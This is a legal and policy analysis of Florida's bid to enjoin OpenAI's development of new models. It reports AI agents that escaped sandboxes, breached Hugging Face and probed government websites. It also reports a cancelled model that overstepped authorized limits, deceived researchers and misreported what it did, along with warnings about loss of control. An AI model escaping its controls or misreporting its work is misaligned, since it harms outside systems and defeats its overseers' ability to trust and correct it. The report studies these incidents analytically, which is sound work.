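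However, the investigations were not finished, and the sources expected the total to grow. An agent that tries and fails to escape a sandbox has still shown what it would do in a weaker one. The article is therefore decent evidence that misbehavior is common in the most advanced models and that companies were publicly disclosing only a small part of it. It is weaker as courtroom evidence because Mills relied on unnamed sources, whom OpenAI's lawyers cannot question. OpenAI would find it much harder to dispute METR's findings and its own admissions.

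### The extinction argument

In the motion's most dramatic claim, the state says the defendants themselves concede that ChatGPT "poses an existential risk to the continued survival of humankind," according to *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*. The article names two people whose warnings the state's lawyers use to support this.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, wrote in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He blamed how quickly AI was becoming more capable and the continued difficulty of making models do what people intend. He did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The motion quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Coxon had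 warned the same month that AI could escape human control.

The agent incidents matter more in light of these warnings. Today's agents sometimes evade the controls OpenAI places on them, but the company can still shut them down. If models become more capable faster than researchers learn to control them, a later model might successfully resist being shut down. No court could repair the damage afterward, so Florida argues for intervening before OpenAI builds that model. A judge could take this argument seriously without believing that extinction is likely, since even a small chance of such an enormous loss can justify a precaution.

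Christiano is the more useful of the two for the state because OpenAI can't easily dismiss a board member of its parent foundation as an outsider or a competitor. But he was giving his own opinion, and "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%. His claim is also a forecast, so nobody can check it the way METR's investigators could check what the agents had done in July.

In the motion, Florida attributes the danger to ChatGPT, the service Floridians use, but Christiano was writing about where rapid progress could lead. Neither quotation includes a claim that the chatbot now on sale could wipe out humanity, so the extinction argument supports the third-party approval condition but adds almost nothing to the case for the other five demands. The argument also applies to every company building such models. Anthropic and other rivals could continue if Florida stopped only OpenAI, so the risk Christiano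 described would fall by less than Florida implies.

### What the motion says about children

The motion's quotation about ChatGPT having "no guardrails" for minors comes from Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against harmful online content. He was describing an experiment the group published in August 2025. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The chatbot often gave warnings, but it also gave dangerous advice, sometimes after a researcher said the information was for a presentation. The group then sent the model 60 prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful.

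This is better evidence than a single shocking transcript, because the group asked the same questions many times and counted the results. But the group ran the large-scale part through OpenAI's developer interface, where the model may behave differently from the ChatGPT that a child would use. The experiment also came before OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month and began using its age prediction tool widely in January 2026. Florida wants an order about how ChatGPT treats children now, and the experiment cannot show whether those changes worked.

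The Florida Attorney General's Office begins its complaint by disputing OpenAI's assurances to parents. Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) notes that the complaint opens with a screenshot of the company's parental controls page. The first numbered paragraph reads in full, "Not so." According to the Miami Herald, the rest of the complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed the product to foster emotional dependence and keep people using it. That allegation is the main support for Florida's demands about ChatGPT's human-like manner and long conversations.

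OpenAI says it already protects teenagers. Besides the age prediction tool and the protective version for minors, the company says it is working with mental health experts to improve how the chatbot responds to people in distress, according to WNYC. In a statement to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, the company called its safeguards "industry-leading." These statements don't show how often the age prediction tool takes a 14-year-old for an adult, or how often the protective version still gives a dangerous answer. Repeating the 2025 experiment now, on ordinary ChatGPT accounts, would give the court more useful evidence than either side has offered so far.

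### Suicide and violence

The complaint also blames ChatGPT for suicides. Several families have sued OpenAI on similar grounds. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in court that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times in a long conversation and still give harmful answers.

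The size of ChatGPT's audience makes it difficult to tell how much harm the chatbot causes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 1,500 of every million weekly users in Florida would have such conversations in a given week. Some of them would die by suicide regardless of ChatGPT's answers, so individual deaths cannot show that the chatbot raised the risk. But even a low rate of bad answers would reach many people in danger.

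The state's main example of violence is the shooting at Florida State University. Police say the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where on campus he could kill the most people, and that it answered. The Daily Wire reports that the complaint also cites a double homicide at the University of South Florida and alleges that the killer used ChatGPT in planning it.

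OpenAI's defense that the facts were publicly available is stronger for the question about which ammunition fits a gun than for the one about where to find the most victims. A safeguard should catch the second question even if the answer is public, because it reveals what the person asking has in mind. But the state would still have to show that the answers affected the attack. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, is suing OpenAI in federal court, where the same chat logs are likely to be central.

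### How well the evidence fits the demands

Only the agent incidents and the extinction warnings are very relevant to whether OpenAI should be free to develop new models. The Hugging Face breach is the most relevant because the agents harmed an outside company when OpenAI had not released the model involved. Florida can use it to answer the objection that a model endangers the public only once it goes on sale.

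But the failure occurred while OpenAI was testing a model it had already trained. Mills reports that AI security researchers agree on simple fixes that would prevent some of what made the incident look so dangerous. If they are right, the evidence supports an order about how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents, far narrower than a halt to new models. Other researchers and executives told her they had limited confidence that any company could prevent all such behavior, because the newest models are so persistent and find methods people have not thought of. Their view fits Florida's request better, since it implies that more capable models will defeat better sandboxes too.

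The evidence about users concerns how OpenAI sells ChatGPT, and a judge could accept all of it without restricting new models. It might even weaken the case for restricting them. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest model gave about half as many undesirable answers about self-harm as GPT-4o, the model whose release the complaint challenges. If the company's own measurement is roughly right, a distressed teenager was safer with the newer model.

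One agent incident directly affected ChatGPT's customers. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Neither she nor Stan describes the leak in detail, but it may matter more to a consumer protection case than the attack on RubyGems, because the people affected had trusted OpenAI with their pictures. The other agent incidents could help the state argue that calling ChatGPT safe and reliable is misleading. OpenAI would reply that, by advertising homework help, it made no promise about how an unreleased model behaves in a hacking test.

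The evidence about the agents is the hardest to connect to Florida. Their reported targets were a technology company, a service for programmers, federal websites and an Australian government portal, and no account of the motion identifies a victim in the state. Extinction would threaten Floridians no more than anyone else. The researchers who posed as 13-year-olds tested a product that Florida's children use, but they did not measure harm to any actual child there.

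The evidence of harm in Florida is strongest for the FSU shooting, where the deaths are certain and prosecutors have the chat logs. But it poorly supports the orders the state requested, because none of the six reported demands would require the existing ChatGPT to refuse to help an adult plan an attack. Ikner was 20, so a ban on minors would not have kept him off ChatGPT. Limits on data collection, advertising, first-person language or drawn-out conversations would not have stopped it from answering his questions. The third-party approval condition applies only to models OpenAI has not yet built.

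## The argument that OpenAI has already endorsed such limits

Florida's lawyers also say that OpenAI itself has asked for limits, an argument for restricting future models that depends less on evidence of harm. In a passage of the motion quoted by Stan, they call theirs "a rare request for an injunction" because the defendants "have publicly endorsed it." They add, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

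The image comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. In Florida's analogy, OpenAI knows that competition will tempt it to go too fast, and the court would restrain it. In his video, Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the state's request if he "meant what he said about slowing down." If not, Uthmeier said, the court should do "what OpenAI will not do for itself." According to Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, Uthmeier also says the company has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology.

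OpenAI has never endorsed the injunction itself, and no outlet has reported that Altman took up the dare. But in the weeks before the filing, the company said and did a good deal that a judge could read as agreement with part of the injunction.

### What OpenAI asked lawmakers for

The best support for Florida's argument is a post of 9 September by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules that depend on how capable a model is, including common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted governments to "establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop." If OpenAI could not meet some of those bars without slowing down, he wrote, it should put safety first.

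Lehane came closest to the admission Uthmeier describes when he wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough." His statement applies to any lab working alone, and it is a much weaker claim than saying OpenAI can't control its models.

Some coverage made the proposal sound stricter than it was. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests. In the post itself, Lehane describes such a gate as a check that OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before using it more widely inside the company, but he does not ask Congress to require one.

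The post builds on a longer policy blueprint, in which OpenAI called for "a durable federal framework" based on recent state laws. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes its terms in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A strengthened CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, would enforce the rules. They would include independent audits and give companies no blanket protection from liability. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on the safety of the most advanced models. Florida can point to the audit and liability terms, but OpenAI can answer that it ultimately wanted states to have less power over such models.

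OpenAI supports state laws until Congress acts. In July, Lehane (2026) called this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, meaning that states adopt similar rules and Congress later makes them national. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes it as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Even so, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's approach, which includes mandatory third-party audits.

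In the September post, Lehane backed four more bills, all in California. One, SB 813, would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks, the kind of third party that Florida's condition needs. Another would set independence rules for AI auditors, and a third would require screening of synthetic DNA orders. The fourth, SB 1119, would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for chatbots that act as companions to children. Those measures resemble what Uthmeier wanted in June but do not support his later request for a ban.

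OpenAI first supported a federal audit requirement on or shortly before 15 September, when Lehane met lawmakers in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that he endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a bipartisan bill that would make the largest AI companies submit their language models to outside auditors. The bill was still before Congress then, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

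### Calls to slow down, and two pauses

Altman had also spoken about slowing down, and Uthmeier's dare refers to this. In September he backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slower pace of development. He also discussed a voluntary safety pause, coordinated with rival laboratories, at a staff meeting that had been reported by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) relays Bloomberg's account in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* and notes that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. Such an agreement might also be unlawful because antitrust law limits what rivals may agree to hold back, though Congress could remove that obstacle.

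OpenAI had already slowed some of its own work. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it froze some research projects and restarted them one at a time under tighter controls, according to Yang's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

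OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and the early findings about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that some of this work had resumed but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman expected the delay to affect later releases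 but still planned to launch new models soon. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

The second pause came on Friday 25 September, three days before Florida filed. OpenAI halted training of its latest models until it had more safeguards, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

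OpenAI then dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorized limits and accurately report what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* account that the model also tried to deceive researchers. The model would have been much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The news was out by the evening of 28 September, probably too late for the state's lawyers to use it.

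OpenAI had almost certainly resumed training by November. That month the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published results for two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) and GPT-6.2 Sol in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI might have done most of the work on them before the pause, but it had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior and is very unlikely to have released a successor without training it further.

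### How the proposals compare with Florida's condition

| | Florida's third-party approval condition | The national rules OpenAI wants | OpenAI's own pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | OpenAI and Altman | The few laboratories with the most capable models | OpenAI |
| Who decides | An unnamed outsider, under a Florida judge | Independent assessors and federal officials | OpenAI's leadership |
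| At what stage | While OpenAI develops new models | Testing and audits, with possible limits on development | During training or before release |
| Legal authority | A court order under existing Florida law | A new act of Congress | Company policy |

Florida and OpenAI are closest on when limits should apply. By adopting a framework that requires safeguards during development, OpenAI gave up the argument that regulators should leave a model alone until customers can use it. Lehane went further by inviting governments to help decide when development should stop. OpenAI's lawyers will therefore find it awkward to argue in court that outsiders should have no say over unreleased models.

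Florida and OpenAI are much further apart on who decides. An auditor examines a company and reports what it finds, whereas the outside overseer Florida wants could keep OpenAI from starting work. A financial auditor can refuse to sign a company's accounts, but that doesn't close the company. CBS News's description of the bill includes a duty to submit to audits but no duty to wait for approval, and OpenAI supports only parts of the bill. Lehane's "shared safety bars" could eventually work like a permit, but he left open who would decide whether a laboratory had met them. Yang reports that in August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would revise its framework and planned to involve outside organizations, but he did not offer them a veto.

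### OpenAI's reply and the hockey helmet problem

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that policy should cover the entire industry, but he did not deny that states have a role. His answer fits what the company had been asking for all month, as Lehane wanted the rules to bind every leading laboratory and Altman wanted rivals to pause too.

Someone can want a rule for everyone and refuse to follow it alone without being a hypocrite. In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of ice hockey players, many of whom went without helmets but would have voted to make them compulsory. A player who wore a helmet when others didn't gave up a small advantage, but nobody would be at a disadvantage if everyone had to wear one. Voting for the rule would not oblige a player to wear a helmet while everyone else played without. Florida's argument has the same weakness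 if OpenAI supported limits only on the condition that they also covered its rivals.

Lehane also promised that when a safety risk was unacceptable, OpenAI would "slow or stop the development or deployment" of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and he did not make this conditional on what Anthropic or Google did. Florida could build a better argument on that promise than on OpenAI's lobbying. It could ask the judge to make OpenAI keep its published commitments and let an outsider check that it had. Such an order would be much narrower than the one Florida requested, and Pusateri's reply would be a weak answer to it.

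Backing a bill is not legal consent to an injunction. Parties to a lawsuit can agree on an order and ask the judge to sign it, but OpenAI has made no such agreement. Its statements are useful to Florida as evidence, because a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own words against it. They help show that OpenAI considers development itself risky, but not that it broke Florida law or that a Highlands County judge should choose the remedy. Judges also have a practical reason to be careful, because if asking Congress for regulation made a company easier to restrain in court, its lawyers would advise it to stop.

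### A halt at OpenAI alone

The effect of stopping only OpenAI depends on which danger the judge has in mind. Whatever rivals did, a halt would reduce the risk that OpenAI's own agents will damage someone else's systems while the company trains and tests new models. It would do much less to reduce the risk that some company will build a model nobody can control.

The halt might even do harm, because customers who wanted a more capable model could go to a competitor, and OpenAI's rivals have had similar trouble. Liu notes that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its safety tests in July. In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models from both companies had taken unauthorized actions online. Moving business from OpenAI to Anthropic would not obviously make anyone safer, and a less careful company might gain more from the halt than Anthropic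 would.

OpenAI could not easily absorb a long stoppage. In the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Liu relays, its revenue was $6.7 billion and its operating loss $12.3 billion, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion. But these figures also support Florida's case, because a company that is losing money and trailing a rival has strong reasons to decide that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's competitors are also tempted to keep building, which is why OpenAI wants limits that bind everyone and also why its own promises may not hold.

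### Whether the pauses help OpenAI or Florida

OpenAI can argue that the pauses make an order unnecessary. It stopped training without a court order, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests found a problem. It had also improved its monitoring since July, when researchers took about a week to discover the Hugging Face breach. By August, Liu reports, the company was aiming for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, using about 20% as much computing power for monitoring as for running the monitored models. That is a lot of computing power, and a company that cared only about appearances would probably have used less.

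Florida answers that the pauses were voluntary. US courts have long been wary of defendants who stop a practice when threatened with a lawsuit. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a court can still issue an injunction after a defendant voluntarily stops, though the plaintiff must show a real danger that the violation will recur. Because OpenAI openly planned to resume training, Florida would not have to prove that training would resume, but it would still have to prove that training is a violation.

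The pauses also show that stopping is possible, which makes it harder for OpenAI to call any halt unthinkable. But Florida's evidence code generally bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after the harm to prove negligence or a product defect, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. Plaintiffs may use such measures to prove that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes it. And a pause of a few weeks, on terms OpenAI chose, is weak evidence that the company could survive one as long as the lawsuit.

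Florida's strongest point is that outsiders could not tell whether the pauses had worked. OpenAI was selling Astra about five weeks after being unable to rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. The new safeguards may have justified that, but customers had to take the company's word for it. Liu reports that some commenters in August called the process a black box, and others suspected that "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. An independent reviewer could have settled both doubts, even without the power to forbid training.

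On balance, the pauses support Florida's case for outside checking more than its case for a halt. They also helped the state less as time passed. In September it could have asked the judge to hold OpenAI to a pause the company had already chosen, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market and the same order would have stopped work that had resumed.

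## Whether Florida law allows such an injunction

OpenAI's public support for limits might make a judge more comfortable with an order, but Florida still needs a legal basis for one. It has to meet the state's test for temporary injunctions with the ten counts it has brought. Part of that test is easier for the state to meet than for a private company. The limits on advertising and children's data fit the counts fairly well, but the halt on development does not.

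### The four-part test

A party that wants a temporary injunction in Florida has to prove four things:

1. a substantial likelihood that it will win the case
2. a likelihood of irreparable harm if the court does not act
3. the lack of an adequate remedy at law, which usually means that money paid later would not make up for the harm
4. that the order would serve the public interest

A party that fails any one part of the test for a temporary injunction loses the motion. The First District Court of Appeal applied this test in *Holland M. Ware Charitable Foundation v. Tamez Pine Straw* (2022), where it called a temporary injunction an extraordinary remedy that courts should grant sparingly.

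The Leon County Circuit Court's *Order on Emergency Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2024) shows how one trial judge applied the test. The sponsor of a ballot measure on abortion rights asked the court to stop a state health agency's statements about the measure. The judge ruled mainly that voters should settle the dispute, but also found that the sponsor would have lost for lack of evidence. It had presented no witnesses for the other side to cross-examine and no evidence that the agency had misled anyone. The judge wrote that media articles "are not a reliable substitute for testimony subject to cross examination."

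That reasoning is a problem for Florida, because its motion relies partly on an Axios article and its complaint cites the press in many footnotes. Lawyers from the attorney general's office were on the winning side in Leon County. The Leon County order does not bind a judge in Highlands County, but it follows appeal court decisions that require evidence at a contested hearing and clear factual findings on all four points. The state would probably need METR's investigators or OpenAI's own staff to testify about the agents, and an expert on children to testify about ChatGPT. OpenAI's advertisements and blog posts are easier to use because they are the company's own words.

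The state's timing may also hurt its case. In *Wreal v. Amazon.com* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an unexplained five-month delay undercut a company's claim that it needed urgent relief. Florida waited almost four months after suing to ask for the injunction. It can explain much of that delay, since the case spent part of the summer in federal court and the worst agent incident happened in July. The delay is harder to explain for advertising and children's data, which the state was already complaining about in June.

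### What changes when the state sues

FDUTPA gives the attorney general broader tools than an ordinary plaintiff has. Section 501.207 lets the office sue to stop anyone who has violated the act, is violating it or is likely to violate it. The section also lets a judge freeze a company's assets, appoint a receiver to run it or dissolve it. The most useful power for Florida allows the judge to place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities, to keep the defendant from going back into the same type of business. The legislature probably had serial fraudsters in mind, but the text does not limit the power to them.

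Florida courts also relax the test when a government enforces the law. In *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995), an appeal court explained that courts presume irreparable harm and disregard other legal remedies when a government seeks an injunction under its police power, which is its general authority to protect public health and safety. If the Highlands County judge applies that rule, the state will have to show only two of the test's four parts: that it is likely to win and that the order would serve the public.

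OpenAI can argue for a narrow reading of the presumption. Many of the cases that apply it involve local governments enforcing zoning rules or similar ordinances, where a judge can fairly easily tell whether someone has broken the rule. "Unfair" is a vaguer standard, and a judge who presumed harm before deciding whether a practice was unfair would be accepting much of the state's case without proof. The presumption also fits poorly with the negligence and product liability counts, which rest on the same common law that private plaintiffs use.

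FDUTPA does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so OpenAI is likely to argue that the suicides and shootings belong under other counts. Florida would answer that it wants to stop a business practice and cites the deaths only to show why the practice is unfair.

### Limits on marketing, minors and data

Each of these five orders has a count that supports it, though the complaint did not ask for all of them as final relief.

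| Requested order | Count that best supports it | Similar permanent injunction in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No false claims that ChatGPT is safe, accurate or reliable | Deceptive practices (count 3) | Yes |
| No ChatGPT for minors | Unfair practices (count 1) | No |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent | Unfair practices based on COPPA (count 4) | Yes |
| A less human-like manner | Deceptive practices (count 3) | Only a general ban on practices that violate FDUTPA |
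| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | Unfair practices (count 1) | Only the same general ban |

The order on advertising is among the easiest to support. The attorney general does not have to prove that any particular customer believed the advertisements. OpenAI's usual defense would be puffery, the rule that a vague boast is not deceptive because nobody takes it literally. The complaint quotes Altman's line about a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket," which may well be puffery. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. That claim is measurable, so the puffery defense wouldn't cover it, but it may be true. A careful judge would consider each claim separately and bar only those the state had shown to be misleading.

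The data order has the strongest legal basis. Congress treats a breach of COPPA as an unfair or deceptive practice, and FDUTPA allows claims based on other laws against such practices. The public interest is also easy to show, because OpenAI would lose little by following a rule that already binds it. Florida's difficulty would be proving at a hearing what the complaint only alleges about young users and OpenAI's knowledge of them.

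The ban on minors is less well matched to the count it rests on, in which the state faults OpenAI for giving children access without adequate age checks or parental consent. The obvious remedy is to require those checks and that consent, which would not exclude a 17-year-old whose parents approve. Florida's legislature took a milder approach to social media in 2024, when it barred accounts for children under 14 but let 14- and 15-year-olds have them with a parent's permission. The state can cite that law as evidence of a public policy of protecting children online, but OpenAI can use it to argue that a total ban goes too far.

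Florida's case against ChatGPT's human-like manner is weaker. The complaint describes a 2025 experiment in which people chatted with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then had to guess which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 more often than the person. But someone who opens ChatGPT knows that it is software, so the experiment does not show that OpenAI deceives its customers.

The claim about long conversations is stronger. The complaint cites ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default and lets it use details from earlier conversations. The state says this simulates a personal connection and draws people into using the chatbot more. Whether that is unfair depends on the test the judge uses. The complaint relies on an older definition of unfairness. In *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond* (2014), a Florida appeal court used a stricter federal test, under which the harm must be substantial,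 consumers must not be reasonably able to avoid it, and it must outweigh the practice's benefits. Many adults find memory useful and can turn it off. The state would have a stronger argument if it focused on children, who are less able to recognize the risk.

Irreparable harm is also easiest to show for children, even without the presumption, because money cannot undo an eating disorder or a suicide. An adult who bought a subscription because of a misleading advertisement could get a refund, so the advertising order depends more on the presumption.

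### Unfair practices as a basis for the halt

The first count is also the best support for the third-party approval condition, because it includes an allegation of inadequate safety testing. Florida can argue that OpenAI has skimped on testing before and is likely to do so again, which is enough under section 501.207.

The state's main example is GPT-4o. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch to the day before a Google release and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI but gave it only 1–2%, mostly on the company's oldest and worst hardware. If witnesses confirmed these accounts, a judge could reasonably doubt that OpenAI will test its next model properly without supervision.

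OpenAI's best argument is that FDUTPA doesn't cover developing a model. The act covers unfair practices in "trade or commerce," which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. The GPT-4o allegations don't bring development under the act, because they are about releasing a model too soon. The judge could address that by restricting the next release without restricting research.

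Florida could reply that developing models is part of the service, because customers' data is part of what they give OpenAI in return for ChatGPT. Florida notes in its complaint that ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use customers' conversations to improve its models. But this argument would naturally lead to an order against training on Floridians' conversations, and OpenAI could comply while continuing to build models with other data.

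### Negligence and product liability

OpenAI has already shown how it might answer the counts based on negligence and defective products. Victims and a victim's family have sued the company over the Florida State University shooting, and it has asked a federal court to dismiss three of those suits. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one woman's suit, it added that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

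These are arguments from other cases, and OpenAI has not publicly made them against the motion. By early December 2026 no outlet had reported a ruling on them. A decision would not bind the Highlands County judge, but it would be influential, because federal courts apply Florida law to claims like these. (The company has also raised a free speech defense, which the widow of one victim disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.)

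In Florida, a third party's crime does not always shield a defendant from liability. In *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car Systems* (1977), the Florida Supreme Court let a crash victim sue a rental company that had left a car unattended with the keys in it. A thief caused the crash, but the theft was foreseeable. The families can argue that violence was just as foreseeable from the gunman's questions. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that, according to authorities, ChatGPT told him an attack can get more media attention if children are involved. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing in the shooting.

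For the halt on development, though, the agent incidents matter more than the shooting. This defense helps OpenAI very little with those incidents, because OpenAI's own agents, not an outside criminal, broke into Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running.

Florida has a decent negligence argument. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the state's supreme court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to take care. After the July escape, OpenAI could hardly call another one unforeseeable. But negligence also requires an injury, and the main remedy is compensation. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but the attorney general's office has suffered none, and no known victim of the agents is in Florida. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists damages and disgorgement (giving up profits)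 among the remedies the state wants. OpenAI will argue that such requests show money is an adequate remedy for these counts.

The product liability counts depend first on whether ChatGPT is a product. The closest Florida ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the makers of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Orlando let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a presentation hosted by George Mason University, notes that the judge later refused to let the defendants appeal the question early. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling.

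If the Highlands County judge follows *Garcia*, Florida can challenge design choices such as memory and weak age checks. It would have more trouble challenging ChatGPT's factual answers about weapons, which look more like ideas than design. Even a complete victory on this point would do little to support the requested halt on new models. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court adopted strict liability for articles that a manufacturer places on the market, which leaves out models still in training.

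### Public nuisance

A public nuisance claim avoids some of these problems because it protects the general public and does not require a sale. Courts have long used such claims to stop dangerous activities, such as storing explosives near houses, without waiting for an accident. Florida could compare OpenAI's agents to explosives, since the next group to escape might attack a hospital or a power company in the state.

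The state's nuisance statutes give the attorney general a quick procedure. Section 60.05 lets the office sue to end a nuisance and lets the judge issue a temporary injunction on proper proof. But the definition of nuisance it relies on covers a "building, booth, tent, or place" that harms the community. OpenAI will say a chatbot is none of these and that the company does not train its models at any known place in Florida. The section also protects lawful business that does not contribute to the nuisance, which would cover much of OpenAI's research.

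Common-law nuisance can cover more than buildings, but Florida's courts have been unwilling to use it for general regulation. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County asked a court to declare gun makers' business methods a nuisance and order the makers to redesign their guns. An appeal court refused, saying the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts, which was the legislature's job. OpenAI can make the same objection to a judge-made approval system for AI.

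Unlike gun makers, who lose control of a gun once they sell it, OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its test agents on computers it controls, so it can't blame later owners. Even so, if the state proved a real threat to Florida, a judge could order OpenAI to secure its sandboxes without stopping it from building models.

### Harm and the public interest in a halt

Even with a suitable count, Florida would need the presumption of irreparable harm more for the halt than for the other orders. The test requires irreparable harm to be likely, and does not require a judge to multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. The "meaningful risk" in Christiano's warning may be well short of likely. A repeat of the agents' intrusions is much more likely, but money could probably repair most of the known damage.

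The state would argue that an injunction serves the public interest because voters elected the attorney general to protect them and no research program is worth an uncontrollable AI. OpenAI would respond that customers are waiting for better models and that competitors would keep building them. A county judge would have little basis for weighing these claims without extensive expert evidence, and might well conclude that legislators should weigh them instead.

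### Preserving the status quo

A temporary injunction is supposed to preserve the status quo until trial. In *Bowling v. National Convoy & Trucking Co.* (1931), the Florida Supreme Court defined the status quo as the last peaceful, uncontested condition before the dispute. Florida courts use that condition, rather than the one on the day of the hearing, because a defendant could otherwise benefit from starting the disputed conduct early.

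That definition is hard to apply to ChatGPT. Minors have been able to use it since soon after its launch in 2022, and the state did not sue until 2026. Florida could argue that an unlawful practice never counts as a status quo worth protecting, but whether these practices are unlawful is the main issue for trial.

The definition favors OpenAI on new models because the company had developed models for years and the complaint did not challenge that. An order based on OpenAI's September pause would have turned a short interruption into the norm.

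Before trial, courts are also more cautious about mandatory orders, which require a party to act, than about orders not to do something, and they usually want an especially clear legal right before granting one. A ban on particular advertisements would only require OpenAI to stop running them, while age checks would require it to build and run a system. A judge may well treat the third-party approval condition as mandatory because, although it is worded as a prohibition, OpenAI could continue its main business only by designing safeguards and persuading an outsider to accept them.

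### An order no broader than the wrong

In *DeRitis v. AHZ Corp.* (1984), a Florida appeals court said that judges must tailor an injunction to the case and must not restrict conduct that doesn't cause the harm. A halt on all new models would fail that test because it would cover even a better age-prediction tool.

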